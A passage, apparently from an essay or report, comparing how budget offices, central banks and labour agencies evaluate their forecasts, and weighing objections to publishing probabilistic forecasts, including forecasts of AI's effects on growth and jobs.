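| Bank of England | Available, with code | Yes, from past errors | Yes | Bernanke |
| Federal Reserve | Staff forecasts secret for years | Yes, from past errors | Yes | Academics |

Budget offices and central banks do best, probably because their errors soon show up in tax receipts or inflation. Among institutions that forecast jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is far ahead of the World Economic Forum. But outsiders can't compare its projections with a rival's, because the BLS knows of no similar occupational projections that don't derive in some way from its own.

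Outside evaluation is also more useful than asking users what they think. When the IMF's evaluators surveyed government officials, three-quarters thought the IMF's growth forecasts for their own country were "about right". Only half of respondents at global financial institutions thought the forecasts were about right.

None of these institutions publishes AI forecasts that can be checked for calibration, as the best of them do for growth or inflation. The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, but it doesn't state how likely the true figure is to fall within that range, and no agency measures how much growth AI caused.

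### Objections to publishing probabilities

#### A forecast can change what it predicts

If a government responds to a forecast of clerical job losses by retraining clerks, fewer of them may lose their jobs, and the forecast will look wrong. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, as an official recession warning might.

In principle, an issuer can allow for how people will respond to its forecast. Suppose mass layoffs have a 60% chance if the government does nothing, and each 10 points of published probability prompts enough retraining to lower the true chance by 5 points. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 30%, whereas publishing 40% would lower it to 40%, matching the forecast. Issuers rarely know the size of the response this precisely.

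When a forecast could prompt a policy that changes the outcome, a practical answer is to publish separate forecasts with and without that policy. Karger and colleagues asked economists for such forecasts. The economists expected that, if AI progress is rapid, a retraining programme would raise labour force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, or about 2.8 million people. Nobody can score the forecast for the option the government didn't choose, but this matters less for annual forecasts of hundreds of occupations, since few of them would prompt any policy response.

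#### Officials face political pressure

IMF economists would need some courage to tell a member government that AI has a one-in-three chance of cutting employment in its country by a tenth. They already have to justify any forecast that differs from others'. People at the Bank of England told Bernanke that including a likely but unannounced tax or spending policy in the forecast could look like pre-empting the government.

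Calculating ranges from past errors gives some protection, because no official has to choose the probability. Leaving the forecast to staff also helps. The Fed's staff feel free to use their best guess about future budgets because their forecast is secret at the time. An institution could deposit a sealed forecast with an outside archive and open it after the target date. This would build an honest record, but a minister couldn't use the forecast while it was sealed. For forecasts that would embarrass a government, the objection largely stands.

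#### Probabilities confuse the public

The Bank of England has conceded that fan charts did not tell the public about risks effectively. Most of the journalists and financial market participants Bernanke interviewed saw little value in them as a way to communicate, and the media rarely show them. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely, and the proposal to retire the charts was one of the main topics.

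This objection is a good reason to keep fan charts off the front page, but it doesn't justify withholding the numbers. Analysts need only a downloadable spreadsheet to score the forecasts, and budget planners need the probabilities even if newspapers ignore them.

#### A good record may not survive a structural change

Reifschneider and Tulip warned that their ranges assume future errors will resemble past ones, and that forecast accuracy has changed substantially before. The RMSE of the Bank of England's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. An 80% range calculated from the earlier errors would have been the forecast plus or minus about 0.8 points. If the later errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, that range would have contained only about 16% of outcomes.

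A track record still helps in choosing between forecasters, since the Bank's inflation forecasts remained about as good as the alternatives even when all of them were far off. Scoring many short-range forecasts would also reveal a breakdown in accuracy within a few years. But scoring can't provide a warning beforehand, which a government needs when deciding whether to build power stations or expand universities.

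The strongest objection for AI is that past forecast errors may be a poor guide if progress speeds up, and better record-keeping can't fully answer it. An issuer could publish one range for a future in which AI advances at about its past pace and another for a future of rapid progress, with the probability of each future. It could base the first range on past errors, but the second would depend on judgement, and the issuer should label it that way.
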